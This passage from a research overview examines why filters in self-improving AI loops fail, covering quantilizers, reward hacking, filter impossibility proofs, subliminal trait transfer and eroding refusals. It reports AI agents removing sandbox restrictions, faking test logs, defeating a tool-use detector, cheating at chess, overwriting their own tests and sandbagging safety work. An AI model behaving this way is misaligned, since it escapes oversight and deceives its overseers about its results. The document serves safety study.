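where D(a) is the action's probability in the base. Actions below the cut-off have probability zero, and an action exactly at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left. No action is more than 1/q times likelier than in the base. For any cost that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base's, whether or not anyone thought to measure that cost. With q at 0.1, the multiple is 10.

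Suppose 1,000 changes are equally likely, and the one with the highest score would destroy the system's backups. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring change would choose the destructive one every time. The 0.1-quantilizer chooses at random from the top 100, so it would pick the destructive change 1 percent of the time.

The best of 10 has the same tenfold limit as the quantilizer, but its choice falls on average at about the 91st percentile of the base, compared with the 95th for the quantilizer. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same limit achieves a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

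Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the score differed from the real goal. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a robot that leaned over and fell. Quantilizers, which learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than reinforcement learning on the real goal in all three tasks. But they clearly beat imitating all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. The guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, while these were neural networks trained on a limited number of examples.

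### How the limits weaken over many rounds

Both limits apply to a single choice. If one sample in 1,000 is bad and a loop takes the best of 10 in each of 100 rounds, it draws 1,000 samples in all, and the chance that it chooses at least one bad sample can reach 63 percent. With one sample per round, the chance would be 9.5 percent.

Selection can raise the probability of harm much more when the harm needs several steps. Suppose five changes are harmless individually but together disable a safeguard, and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing in its round. Without selection, all five occur in about 3 runs in 10 million. If the score favours each of them, choosing the best of 10 raises each chance to 40 percent and the chance of all five to about 1 percent. Choosing the best of 10 can multiply the chance of one step by at most 10, so it can multiply the chance of all five by at most 10⁵.

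Each round's limit is relative to the current proposer's rate of bad proposals, which accepted changes can raise. If those changes have made bad proposals five times as common, a limit of ten times the new rate is fifty times the original rate.

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by treating the unknown cost as a penalty at each step. This generalises earlier work that assumed costs in different rounds were independent. A penalty at each step is a poor fit for a safeguard that fails only after five particular changes, unless the state description records which changes the system has already made.

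### Rare but very large errors

The limit on bad outcomes doesn't guarantee that selection will achieve anything good. Suppose candidates' true gains follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The score is accurate except for one candidate in 1,000, which triggers a bug that adds between 100 and 1,000 points. The bug is unrelated to the candidate's true gain.

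| Candidates per round | Chance that the winner triggered the bug | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.01 |

Testing more candidates improves the winner at first. As the number grows, almost every winner is a candidate with an unusually large error, and testing 10,000 candidates is no better than testing one. The best-of-n limit still holds, but 0.1 percent times 10,000 is 1,000 percent, so the limit no longer rules anything out.

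Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall as in the table, or fall and then rise. They also give a method for finding the turning point, but it requires some candidates whose true quality is known.

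Which pattern appears depends partly on how common very large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error, and study candidates scoring above a threshold t. If V and X are independent and large errors are rare enough, as with a normal distribution, the average of V grows without limit as t rises, provided V itself has no upper limit. If X has a heavy tail (extreme errors become rare only slowly) and V doesn't, the average of V returns to what it was without selection, because a very high score almost always comes from a very large error.

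Keeping a system close to its base, which developers often do by penalising KL divergence during training, may not prevent this. Suppose the base model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t². It can be trained to score above one million once in 100,000 answers and otherwise behave as before. Its average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015, so a penalty on it would hardly discourage the change.

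The evidence on real scores is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, networks trained to predict human ratings, on tens of thousands of texts. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. A direct search for texts with extreme rewards found only texts with modest rewards, and these were so improbable that using them would have moved the model far from its base. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, and a coding agent that can overwrite its score can produce errors of any size.

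A bounded score prevents the worst outcome under a KL penalty. A count of tests passed is bounded, but a candidate that passes 60 of 100 tests without tampering still loses to one that reaches 100 by tampering.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that distance from the base can't rank methods by vulnerability, because a large change may go where the score is accurate and a small one may land on a nearby exploit. In one production system, a single prompt edit used vocabulary favoured by the language model acting as judge. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not improve.

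### Why no filter can be both sound and complete

Better measurement would reduce these errors, but Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic filter can eliminate them for every possible candidate.

They call a filter *sound* if it accepts only real improvements and *complete* if it accepts every real improvement. Each property is easy to achieve without the other, since a filter that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. For the proof, a program's true score is 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise its score is 0. The filter is any program that always reaches a verdict. The argument then runs as follows:

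1. Start with a current program that outputs 0, so its true score is 0.
2. Write a candidate that contains the filter's code and can refer to its own code. A standard result in computability theory, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that such a program exists.
3. Have the candidate work out what the filter's verdict on it will be. If the verdict is "accept", it outputs 0. If the verdict is "reject", it outputs 1.
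4. If the filter accepts the candidate, its true score is 0. The filter has accepted something that isn't an improvement, so it isn't sound.
5. If the filter rejects the candidate, its true score is 1. The filter has rejected an improvement, so it isn't complete.

The same proof works for much richer measures of quality, as long as they depend only on what a program does and rate at least one program better than another. For a filter that judges single candidates, the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which showed that no program can correctly answer a nontrivial question about behaviour for every program. The proof by Moser and colleagues also constructs a candidate on which the filter fails.

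They then consider an easier task, in which the system only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals and may read the code that generates the list. This is also impossible. Suppose the first proposal outputs 0 if the system picks it and 1 otherwise, and every other proposal is a copy of the current program. The first proposal then fails if the system picks it and is the only improvement if the system doesn't, so the system can never pick an improvement.

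The theorem also covers a filter that uses coin flips, provided it is wrong at most a third of the time on every candidate. Another program can work through all the possible flips and take the likelier verdict, and that program would be the kind of filter the proof rules out. Hiding the filter's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict verdicts from past ones. A filter that demands a proof, like the one in a Gödel machine, is sound but misses infinitely many improvements. The theorem doesn't cover human reviewers, because nobody has shown that a person's judgement is a program that always finishes.

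This is a worst-case result. It doesn't establish how often such a candidate would turn up, which depends on the proposer. Moser and colleagues note that the construction fails if candidates can't depend on the verdict, which means the proposer never queries the filter, never learns what it accepted and can't model it. Few of the loops that work well meet this condition. AlphaEvolve puts earlier scores in its prompts, and the Darwin Gödel Machine shows the private tests to its diagnosing model.

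### What a time limit restores, and what it misses

Real filters stop each test after a fixed time and try a fixed number of candidates. Moser and colleagues show that a filter under these limits can be both sound and complete, but only with respect to the score within the time limit. Such a filter runs each candidate for up to T steps and takes the first one that scores higher than the current program.

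The self-referring candidate is no longer a problem. It would have to run the filter to work out the verdict on itself, and that takes more than T steps because the filter tests each candidate for T steps. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores zero.

But the measured score can then rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that shows this, and with ten tasks it looks like this:

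| Round | Solved in time | Solved too late | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast but leaves the program unable to solve another task. The filter applies its measure correctly and accepts every update, yet after five rounds the program solves half as many tasks as it did at the start. A proposer that tends to trade slow successes for fast ones is enough to cause this, even without any attempt to deceive the filter.

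A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with a larger budget from time to time. They don't say how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to that schedule. A larger budget also helps only when the losses are slow successes. Running the tests for longer won't reveal anything they omit.

### When the set of candidates keeps growing

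A filter that tests candidates on a sample of data has another difficulty if the agent can keep expanding what it can represent. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with a learner that uses a polynomial to separate two classes of points on a line, and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever that seems to help.

A polynomial of degree d can correctly classify any d + 1 distinct points, however they are labeled. With 50 training examples, degree 49 is enough for a perfect fit even if the labels are random. Raising the degree never makes the best fit worse, so each increase can look justified. But once the degree is high enough to fit any labels, a perfect fit is no evidence that the polynomial will classify new points correctly.

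The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. The standard guarantee for a learner is that enough data will bring it close to the best rule available, whatever the data look like. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if all the rules it could reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. The limit therefore has to cover every version that the agent's way of choosing changes could lead to, not just the current one.

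Their remedy is a filter with two conditions. The candidate must belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K. It must also reduce the error on n validation examples by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting and

ε ≈ √( (K + log(1/δ)) / n )

Here δ is the tolerated risk that the validation data are misleading. If both conditions hold, then with high probability every accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ. This also limits how many changes the loop can accept. For example, if the error starts at 30 percent, the best rule in the family has an error of 10 percent, and τ is one percentage point, the loop can accept at most 20 changes. The loop may reuse the same validation data throughout, provided nobody used them to choose the family or the thresholds.

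The guarantee requires a candidate to improve by a large margin. If the constant in the formula is 1, K is 20 and δ is 5 percent, a candidate has to improve by 9.6 points plus τ with 10,000 examples. With 500 examples, the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the 9.6 points rise to 43. If K is 2,000, the margin is 89 points even with 10,000 examples. No system that edits its own Python code comes near these conditions, and the formula needs a finite VC dimension, which a space of arbitrary programs doesn't have.

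Such systems can still learn. The theorem covers guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of data, and large neural networks regularly do well on new data even though they could have memorised random labels. But developers lose the guarantee that a validation gain is real no matter what the proposer suggests, so they depend on the proposer tending to suggest changes that generalise.

Wang and colleagues add that the agent must not be able to weaken the filter. If the agent can edit the filter, something has to check those edits, and that check needs protection too. They don't claim to have solved this regress.

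### When the source stops mattering

If a filter were good enough, it might not matter where the candidates came from. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes an experiment where this was true. A search program repaired small logic programs that combine eight true-or-false inputs using seven operators, each AND, OR or XOR, which gives 3⁷, or 2,187, possible programs. The checker compared each candidate with the target on all 256 combinations of inputs, so it never made a mistake.

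Lu compared two ways of proposing candidates. One tried them in a fixed order and needed 1,094 checks on average. The other used the same order but skipped any candidate that an earlier failure had ruled out, and it needed 10.42. Both found a correct program for all 2,187 targets. When Lu allowed changes to only four of the operators, both could reach only 81 targets. Skipping candidates reduced the number of checks, but reaching more targets required a wider search space.

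Unlike most loops, the experiment let the search continue until it found a solution and used a checker that covered everything that mattered about a program's behaviour. Programs that pass a check on all 256 inputs behave identically, so it makes no difference which one the proposer finds first. Coding agents, however, can pass the same 500 tests and still differ in many other ways.

How accurate an imperfect filter must be depends on the proposer. Suppose developers want at most a 1 percent chance that 100 independent acceptances include any harmful change, and the filter passes 7 percent of harmless candidates, as before.

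| Harmful share of proposals | Harmful candidates the filter may pass |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1 in 140 |
| 1% | about 1 in 1,400 |
| 50% | about 1 in 140,000 |

The developers also have to confirm that the filter meets the standard. To be 95 percent confident that it passes fewer than 1 in 1,400 harmful candidates, they would need to test it on about 4,300 known harmful examples without an error. For a standard of 1 in 140,000, they would need more than 400,000 examples. A safer proposer allows a looser standard, which is easier both to meet and to verify.

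A majority vote of independent checks can reach such rates if each check is right at least two thirds of the time. Lu proves that a vote of N such checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), so 83 checks bring the error below 1 percent. But repeated calls to one language-model judge aren't independent, because they share its blind spots. Repetition can even raise the harmful share of accepted changes if the filter passes harmful candidates more often than others. Suppose the filter that passes 20 percent of harmful candidates and 7 percent of the rest ran three times, with independent verdicts within each group, and a candidate had to pass every time. The harmful share would rise from 2.8 to 19 percent.

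Biologists have had a similar argument about mutation. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* outlines the classical view, in which populations already contain plenty of variation, so selection determines the outcome and mutation is only a weak pressure. *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation* explains when this holds. If beneficial mutations are common, several compete and the fittest usually wins, however often each one arises. If they are rare, the first to become established tends to take over before a better one appears, so the mutations that arise most often have an advantage.

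Experiments show that the source of changes also affects how many improvements are available. About 54 percent of single-letter mutations in the bacterium *E. coli* are of a type called transitions, compared with 33 percent if all changes were equally likely. In *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) engineered strains ranging from 97 percent transitions to only 2 percent. According to the review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, strains that exaggerated the natural bias had up to ten times fewer beneficial mutations, while strains that favoured the underrepresented types had a wider range of them available. The bacteria had apparently used up many of the improvements their usual mutations could supply.

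How much the proposer influences which edit a self-improving system accepts depends on how many candidates the system compares. Suppose a safe edit would add 5 points to the score and an unsafe one would add 4, and the proposer suggests the safe edit once in 1,000 attempts and the unsafe one once in 100. A loop that accepts the first improvement it finds will take the unsafe edit 91 percent of the time. A loop that collects 10,000 candidates and picks the highest-scoring one will almost certainly have both edits and take the safe one, even though the proposer suggests it less often. If the unsafe edit added 6 points instead, the second loop would almost certainly take it.

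## Unsafe proposals and what passes the filter

That comparison used invented rates for the safe and unsafe edits. To find real rates, researchers have to look at a model's proposals before any are filtered out. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) did this in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* with a program that rewrites itself.

### STOP and its 10,000 rewrites

STOP begins with an improver, a short program that takes some code and a function for scoring it. The improver asks a language model for several better versions of the code and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also code, it can take itself as input:

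Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model and û is the score for improvers. To calculate û, STOP runs an improver on a set of tasks and averages the scores of the solutions it returns. The language model's weights stay fixed.

The main task was learning parity with noise. A program sees strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program must predict the labels of new strings. Average accuracy rose over the first few rounds when GPT-4 wrote the changes, but fell with GPT-3.5. One improver that GPT-4 produced in four rounds also beat the original on five other tasks. On one of them, finding values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, the score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent.

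The improver was supposed to stay within limits on how often it called the language model and the scoring function. When nothing strictly enforced these limits, most early proposals kept to them. But the proposals that ignored them scored better, so the improver selected those. Other proposals left the limits out, with simplicity as the stated reason.

Zelikman and colleagues then added a sandbox, a restriction on what code could do while the system scored it. They asked each model for 10,000 independent rewrites of the first improver and searched the text of each for signs that it had dropped the restriction. In a second set, the code included a warning not to change it.

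GPT-4 dropped the restriction in 42 of its rewrites (0.42 percent) and GPT-3.5 in 12 (0.12 percent). With the warning, the counts were 46 and 17.

GPT-4 wrote the better improvers but dropped the restriction about three and a half times as often. Both rates were slightly higher with the warning, but the increases could easily be chance, and GPT-4's figures are also compatible with the warning cutting its rate by up to about a third. Where the model's comments mentioned the removal, the stated reason was efficiency or something similar.

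A text search is a rough measure because it can flag harmless code and miss a rewrite that got around the restriction in an unexpected way. But it covered every proposal, including those that any filter would have rejected. At GPT-4's rate, a loop would get about four proposals of this kind in every 1,000.

Both of those models are long out of date. In a more recent experiment on a different task, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) had Qwen3.6-27B play chess against a program it could beat only by cheating. The model tried to cheat in 10.9 percent of games.

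Comparing that figure with STOP's can't show whether models have become safer since 2023. The first counts whole games, in which a model has many chances to cheat, while STOP's counts single rewrites of one short program.

### Invented test results

Some of the coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine reported tests they had never run. Sakana AI helped develop the system, and its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that its tests had passed. The log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent went on as if its code had passed. Such fabrication tended to happen when the input had grown very long. It may have been closer to continuing a familiar pattern of text than to planning a deception, but the agent's later steps still relied on false results.

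The researchers then started a new run to fix the problem of invented tool use. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks, with up to one point for a log free of invented tool use and up to one more for using real tools throughout. Over 150 iterations, the system found several genuine remedies, and one agent that did not cheat scored 1.67. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had violated explicit instructions by defeating the measure meant to detect invented tool use, and it had not fixed the problem.

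A filter that took the highest score would have selected the cheat over the partial remedy. People caught the cheat because they could read the archive's record of every change.

The experiment also suggests that a model proposes different changes when it can see the filter. In the main version, agents modifying themselves could not see the code that checked for invented tool use. They cheated more often in the version where they could see it. The researchers give no rates for either version, so the size of the effect is unknown.

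### A fall that nothing selected for

Reward hacking became less common in AIDE², the loop that rewrites a research agent. Srikanth and colleagues measured it on GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. Each agent tried to make kernels faster and saw only the kernels' performance in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train real neural networks and measured the speed again.

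A case counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2 percent faster in isolation but lost over half of its speedup in real training, or crashed there. The test used 38 combinations of kernel and network, none of which had been used to select the agents. The reward hacking rate was 55 percent for the starting agent, 39 percent for both the version accepted at step 47 and Weco's production agent, and 32 percent for the final version.

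That is a fall from 21 cases to 12. If the two agents were equally prone to hacking, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. The definition also covers honest mistakes, such as writing a kernel that crashes in training, so part of the fall could reflect better engineering.

The loop never scored agents on reward hacking, but selection may still have helped reduce it. AIDE² accepts a rewrite based on its results on private data, which penalises solutions that do well only on the public score. An agent that avoids such solutions may also write kernels that work in real use.

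Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites caused the fall. One rewrite that may have contributed adds a reminder to every prompt for writing code that private data will decide the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions. The final agent also has a new rule for avoiding lucky high scores, but when the researchers replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. If the reminder was responsible, it succeeded where the warning in STOP failed, though with a much newer model and a different kind of task.

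### Traits that pass through filtered data

A filter can read every word of a candidate change and still miss its effect. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that have nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
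2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train another model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than it did before, though its training data never mentioned them.

Dubiński and colleagues tested traits that matter more. In one experiment, the teacher played a chess game that it could win only by cheating, and the researchers adjusted its internal activity so that it tried to cheat every time. In another, a hidden trigger made the teacher answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name.

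| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating at chess | Number sequences | Cheated in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |
| French after a woman's name | Number sequences | French in 23.5% of answers | 0.0% after a man's name |
| Skill at counting letters | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |

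Students that trained on numbers from an unaltered model cheated in at most 7.3 percent of games, so training on numbers alone does not explain the chess result. But the chess and French students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the numbers it wrote. Text alone was enough to teach letter counting. On the hardest task, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, the student learned only the format of the outputs from text. Even with the probabilities, it did much worse than the teacher.

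The effect also occurs in agents. According to *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a student agent picked up its teacher's preference for an unsafe kind of action from records of safe behaviour, even after the researchers removed suspicious keywords.

Subliminal learning often fails, however. Dubiński and colleagues note that a liking for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found weaker transfer between different models. It attributes this to the student learning a direction in the teacher's internal activity that is partly specific to the model. Pushing a model's activity in the corresponding direction failed to induce some traits, such as a liking for raccoons, and these traits did not transfer either.

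Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, but disappeared when training adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training data, but in only 12.9 percent without them. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

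Other results suggest that the effect is more general. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new training tasks tested and presents a method that can detect and prevent it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites work showing that the effect is brittle, but its experiments used only teachers and students that started from the same version of a model.

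Self-improving systems can easily meet these conditions, because a new version often shares its base with the version that wrote its training data. SEAL's updates also trained only a small set of added weights. A version that starts from the previous one's weights inherits any unwanted trait directly, so subliminal learning matters more when developers find a bad trait, go back to an earlier version that lacks it, and train that version on data written by the flawed one. The trait might then return even if they check the data for harmful content.

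None of this requires a model to plan for its successors. But Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that the model occasionally reasoned about this unprompted, apparently to protect goals it believed its developers wanted.

### How refusals disappear

An agent can also lose a good trait while it improves at its task. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. Two of the experiments measured how agents responded to requests for harmful code before and after the agents had improved at ordinary programming.

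| What changed | Requests refused | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, over three rounds of fixing bugs | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow, over 20 rounds of optimisation | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

In the first experiment, the agent only added summaries of successful strategies to its input, and the model's weights did not change. In the second, the final workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers to each request and then combined them. The combining step acted as a small filter that tended to favour the most detailed answer. This helps with ordinary programming, but when the request was harmful, the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous.

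Shao and colleagues also tested models trained with Absolute Zero, the system that writes and solves its own programming puzzles. All the models became less safe, and the decline was gradual in runs of 200 training steps. The puzzles contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter that searched them for dangerous content would have accepted them all.

The decline was more sudden in a simulated customer-service agent that remembered its earlier cases. Its safety held steady for about 50 rounds, so a safety test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, but its safety had collapsed by round 60. In between, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began using refunds to get good ratings.

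To test the tools that agents make for themselves, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one for unpacking files. The second could be done with the same tool but involved a possible security risk. Across eight language models, the agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5 percent of cases. The tool itself was flawed in 34.5 percent of all cases. In the other 31 percent, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Inspecting each tool when the agent creates it could at best catch the flawed tools. There is no baseline from before self-improvement, so these figures show how risky the agents' own tools were but not whether the agents had become worse.

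The researchers tried two simple repairs, but neither restored the original level of safety. They told the agent with the coding memory to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent. Extra safety training for one Absolute Zero model raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent.

The loops in these experiments measured programming success or customer ratings and did not measure safety. Adding a refusal test would address that gap, but it would help less with the tools, because their danger often appeared only when the agent used them for a new purpose.

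### When the judge shares the proposer's bias

Many loops use a language model as the filter, often the same model that writes the proposals. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) asked whether a judge's hidden preferences can reach a model that sees only the judge's scores.

The student in their experiments wrote lists of invented words or numbers, eight at a time. The judge was a copy of the same base model, with an added preference for one animal, such as elephants. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text, and training made the student more likely to write lists with high scores. For comparison, the researchers trained a second student from the same starting point with a judge that preferred another animal. Neither animal's name could appear in a list. After 80 training steps, they compared the two students' preferences.

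The experiment covered 48 combinations of student, kind of judge, kind of list and pair of animals. Two failed a preliminary check. In 17, the student's preference moved towards its judge's animal, using a statistical threshold at which about 5 percent of such findings would be false alarms. When the researchers removed only the part of the score on which the two judges differed, the effect disappeared.

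Kim and Choi explain the effect with a covariance, much like the filter's term in the drift formula. To a first approximation, the student's preference moves if the judge gives higher scores to lists that happen to make the preferred animal more probable when the student trains on them. Part of the signal was in the letters of the invented words, because the judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. Another part was in the size of the numbers, because each judge leaned slightly towards larger or smaller ones depending on its animal.

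The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 percent, and in several settings the student's answers hardly changed. Both students were small models, with fewer than two billion parameters. But judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers did affect what the students said, and a long self-improvement run would have far more than 80 steps.

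The researchers did not detect transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Such judges also favoured certain lists, but not the ones that would move this student's preference. This is a reason to choose a judge from another developer, though these experiments don't rule out an effect. Judges from different families can also share ordinary mistakes, such as preferring long and confident explanations.

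### Agents that write their own tests

An agent that writes its own tests can pass on its mistakes more directly. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could revise both its program and the tests for it. The researchers separately measured how well each program played in games the model never saw, under slightly different conditions. For example, some of these games sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

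All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a score of at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests. In 15 of them, the final program played worse than random button presses. GPT-5.5's program for Pong got full marks on the model's own tests but scored −21 in the game, the worst possible result.

A flawed program can pass its tests without any attempt to cheat. If a model writes a program on the assumption that the paddle always moves when told to, the tests it writes are likely to share that assumption, and the program passes. Some models never found a good strategy, while others found one but later overwrote it, and the tests changed to fit the new version.

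Stricter rules for the tests did not reliably help. In one version of the experiment on the game Breakout, models could only make their tests harder. In another, the tests had to show that the program beat a trivial opponent. For four of the six models compared, each rule led to worse final programs than no rule.

Guo and colleagues also give a formal limit on any filter that relies only on evidence the agent can see:

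α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

Here α is the chance of rejecting a good change and β is the chance of accepting a bad one. P₊ and P₋ are the probability distributions of all the visible evidence after a good change and after a bad one, and TV is the largest difference between them for any single event. Suppose that difference is largest for the event that every test passes, which happens after 95 percent of good changes and 90 percent of bad ones. TV is then 0.05, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.95. A filter that accepts only 5 percent of bad changes would have to reject at least 90 percent of good ones, however it weighed the evidence.

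The researchers' remedy is a hidden audit. A fixed program runs the candidate and the current version in games the agent can't see, rejects the candidate if it is clearly worse, and reports only whether the candidate passed. On Breakout, all six models produced better final programs with the audit than with no protection. Gemini 3 Flash's average score rose from 7.9 to 30.0. Showing the agents the audit's scores lowered the results for five of the six models and left one unchanged, though results varied widely between runs.

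A smaller comparison gave each method the same number of proposals. The final programs averaged 7.7 points with no protection and 15.4 with the hidden audit. A filter that used the agent's own tests and kept the previous version after a rejection averaged 13.9. Most of the benefit in this comparison therefore came from keeping good versions, and the hidden audit added only 1.5 points.

The best programs found during the runs were about equally good under all three methods. The audit helped preserve good programs the agents had found, but it did not lead them to propose better ones. It also made mistakes. In one run it accepted a version that scored higher in the audit's games but lower in the final evaluation, and then rejected the next 19 candidates.

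### Work that a model leaves undone

A filter can't supply work that a model could have done but didn't. Suppose a model receives 200 equally hard coding tasks, 100 presented as safety research and 100 as capabilities research. It puts less effort into the safety tasks without reporting this, and completes 20 of them, compared with 30 of the capabilities tasks.

No single result would reveal this, because the model fails to complete most tasks under both descriptions, and an unfinished safety task looks like one that was too hard. The gap appears only when someone compares many tasks that differ mainly in their stated purpose.

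An open refusal would do less damage than poor work presented as an honest attempt, which could lead the researchers to conclude that a promising idea doesn't work. After a refusal, they would know that the work was missing and could discuss the objection or assign the task to someone else.

Developers could restore the balance by discarding 10 of the 30 finished capabilities tasks, but no rule for accepting results would recover the missing safety work.

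## Ways to change what is proposed

To recover that work, developers would have to change what the model attempts. Some measures do this, while others only add another filter. Developers could tell them apart with a log of every edit the model writes, recorded before any check. A rule that rejects edits to the scoring code does not change this log, but keeping the scoring code out of the model's reach does, because the model cannot open or edit it.

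Telling the model what not to do is the easiest way to try to change what it proposes, but a written warning had no measurable effect in STOP. Later systems have done more than warn the model.

### Limits on what an agent may edit

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that works on open scientific problems and can rewrite parts of itself. It may change its prompts, tools, stored lessons and the procedure it uses to improve itself, but not the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the budget or the rules for accepting edits. Agents work in sealed containers that hold no copy of the scoring programs or the hidden data.

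An attempt at self-improvement has five steps:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads the records of recent runs and looks for weaknesses.
2. It writes one edit, along with the evidence for it, the root cause of the problem and the failures that the edit should fix.
3. A fixed program rejects the edit if it touches a protected file or changes more than 12 files.
4. The program tests the edited version on two sets of tasks. It accepts the edit if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the current version's. If the gain is above 0.3, which is suspiciously large, a person has to review it.
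5. The program compares the predicted fixes with the results. A proposer whose predictions keep failing gets fewer turns.

Steps 3 and 4 are filters. The containers shrink the search space, and having to name a root cause may change what the model writes. Step 5 changes the proposal distribution over time by favouring proposers that understand the failures they cite. It could also lose some good changes, because the effects of an unusual idea are hard to predict.

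Ganesan's runs provide almost no evidence about these steps, because no edit from the improving model reached the tests. The only self-written change that was tested was a set of four lessons drawn from earlier runs, such as not repeating searches that had already failed. The lessons raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at 1.000, but doubled the cost, so the program rejected them. Ganesan credits every discovery to the original version of the agent.

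The limits excluded useful changes. Each research run receives a named strategy, and the list of strategies is in protected code. Two of the default strategies, "conservative" and "robust/simple", led agents to return a record solution unchanged. Ganesan rewrote the list by hand for mathematics problems. In the next session, an agent cut the best known solution to a problem in quantum computing from 12 terms to 10. The new strategies probably changed what the agents tried, although Ganesan's notes had also listed the successful approach as untried.

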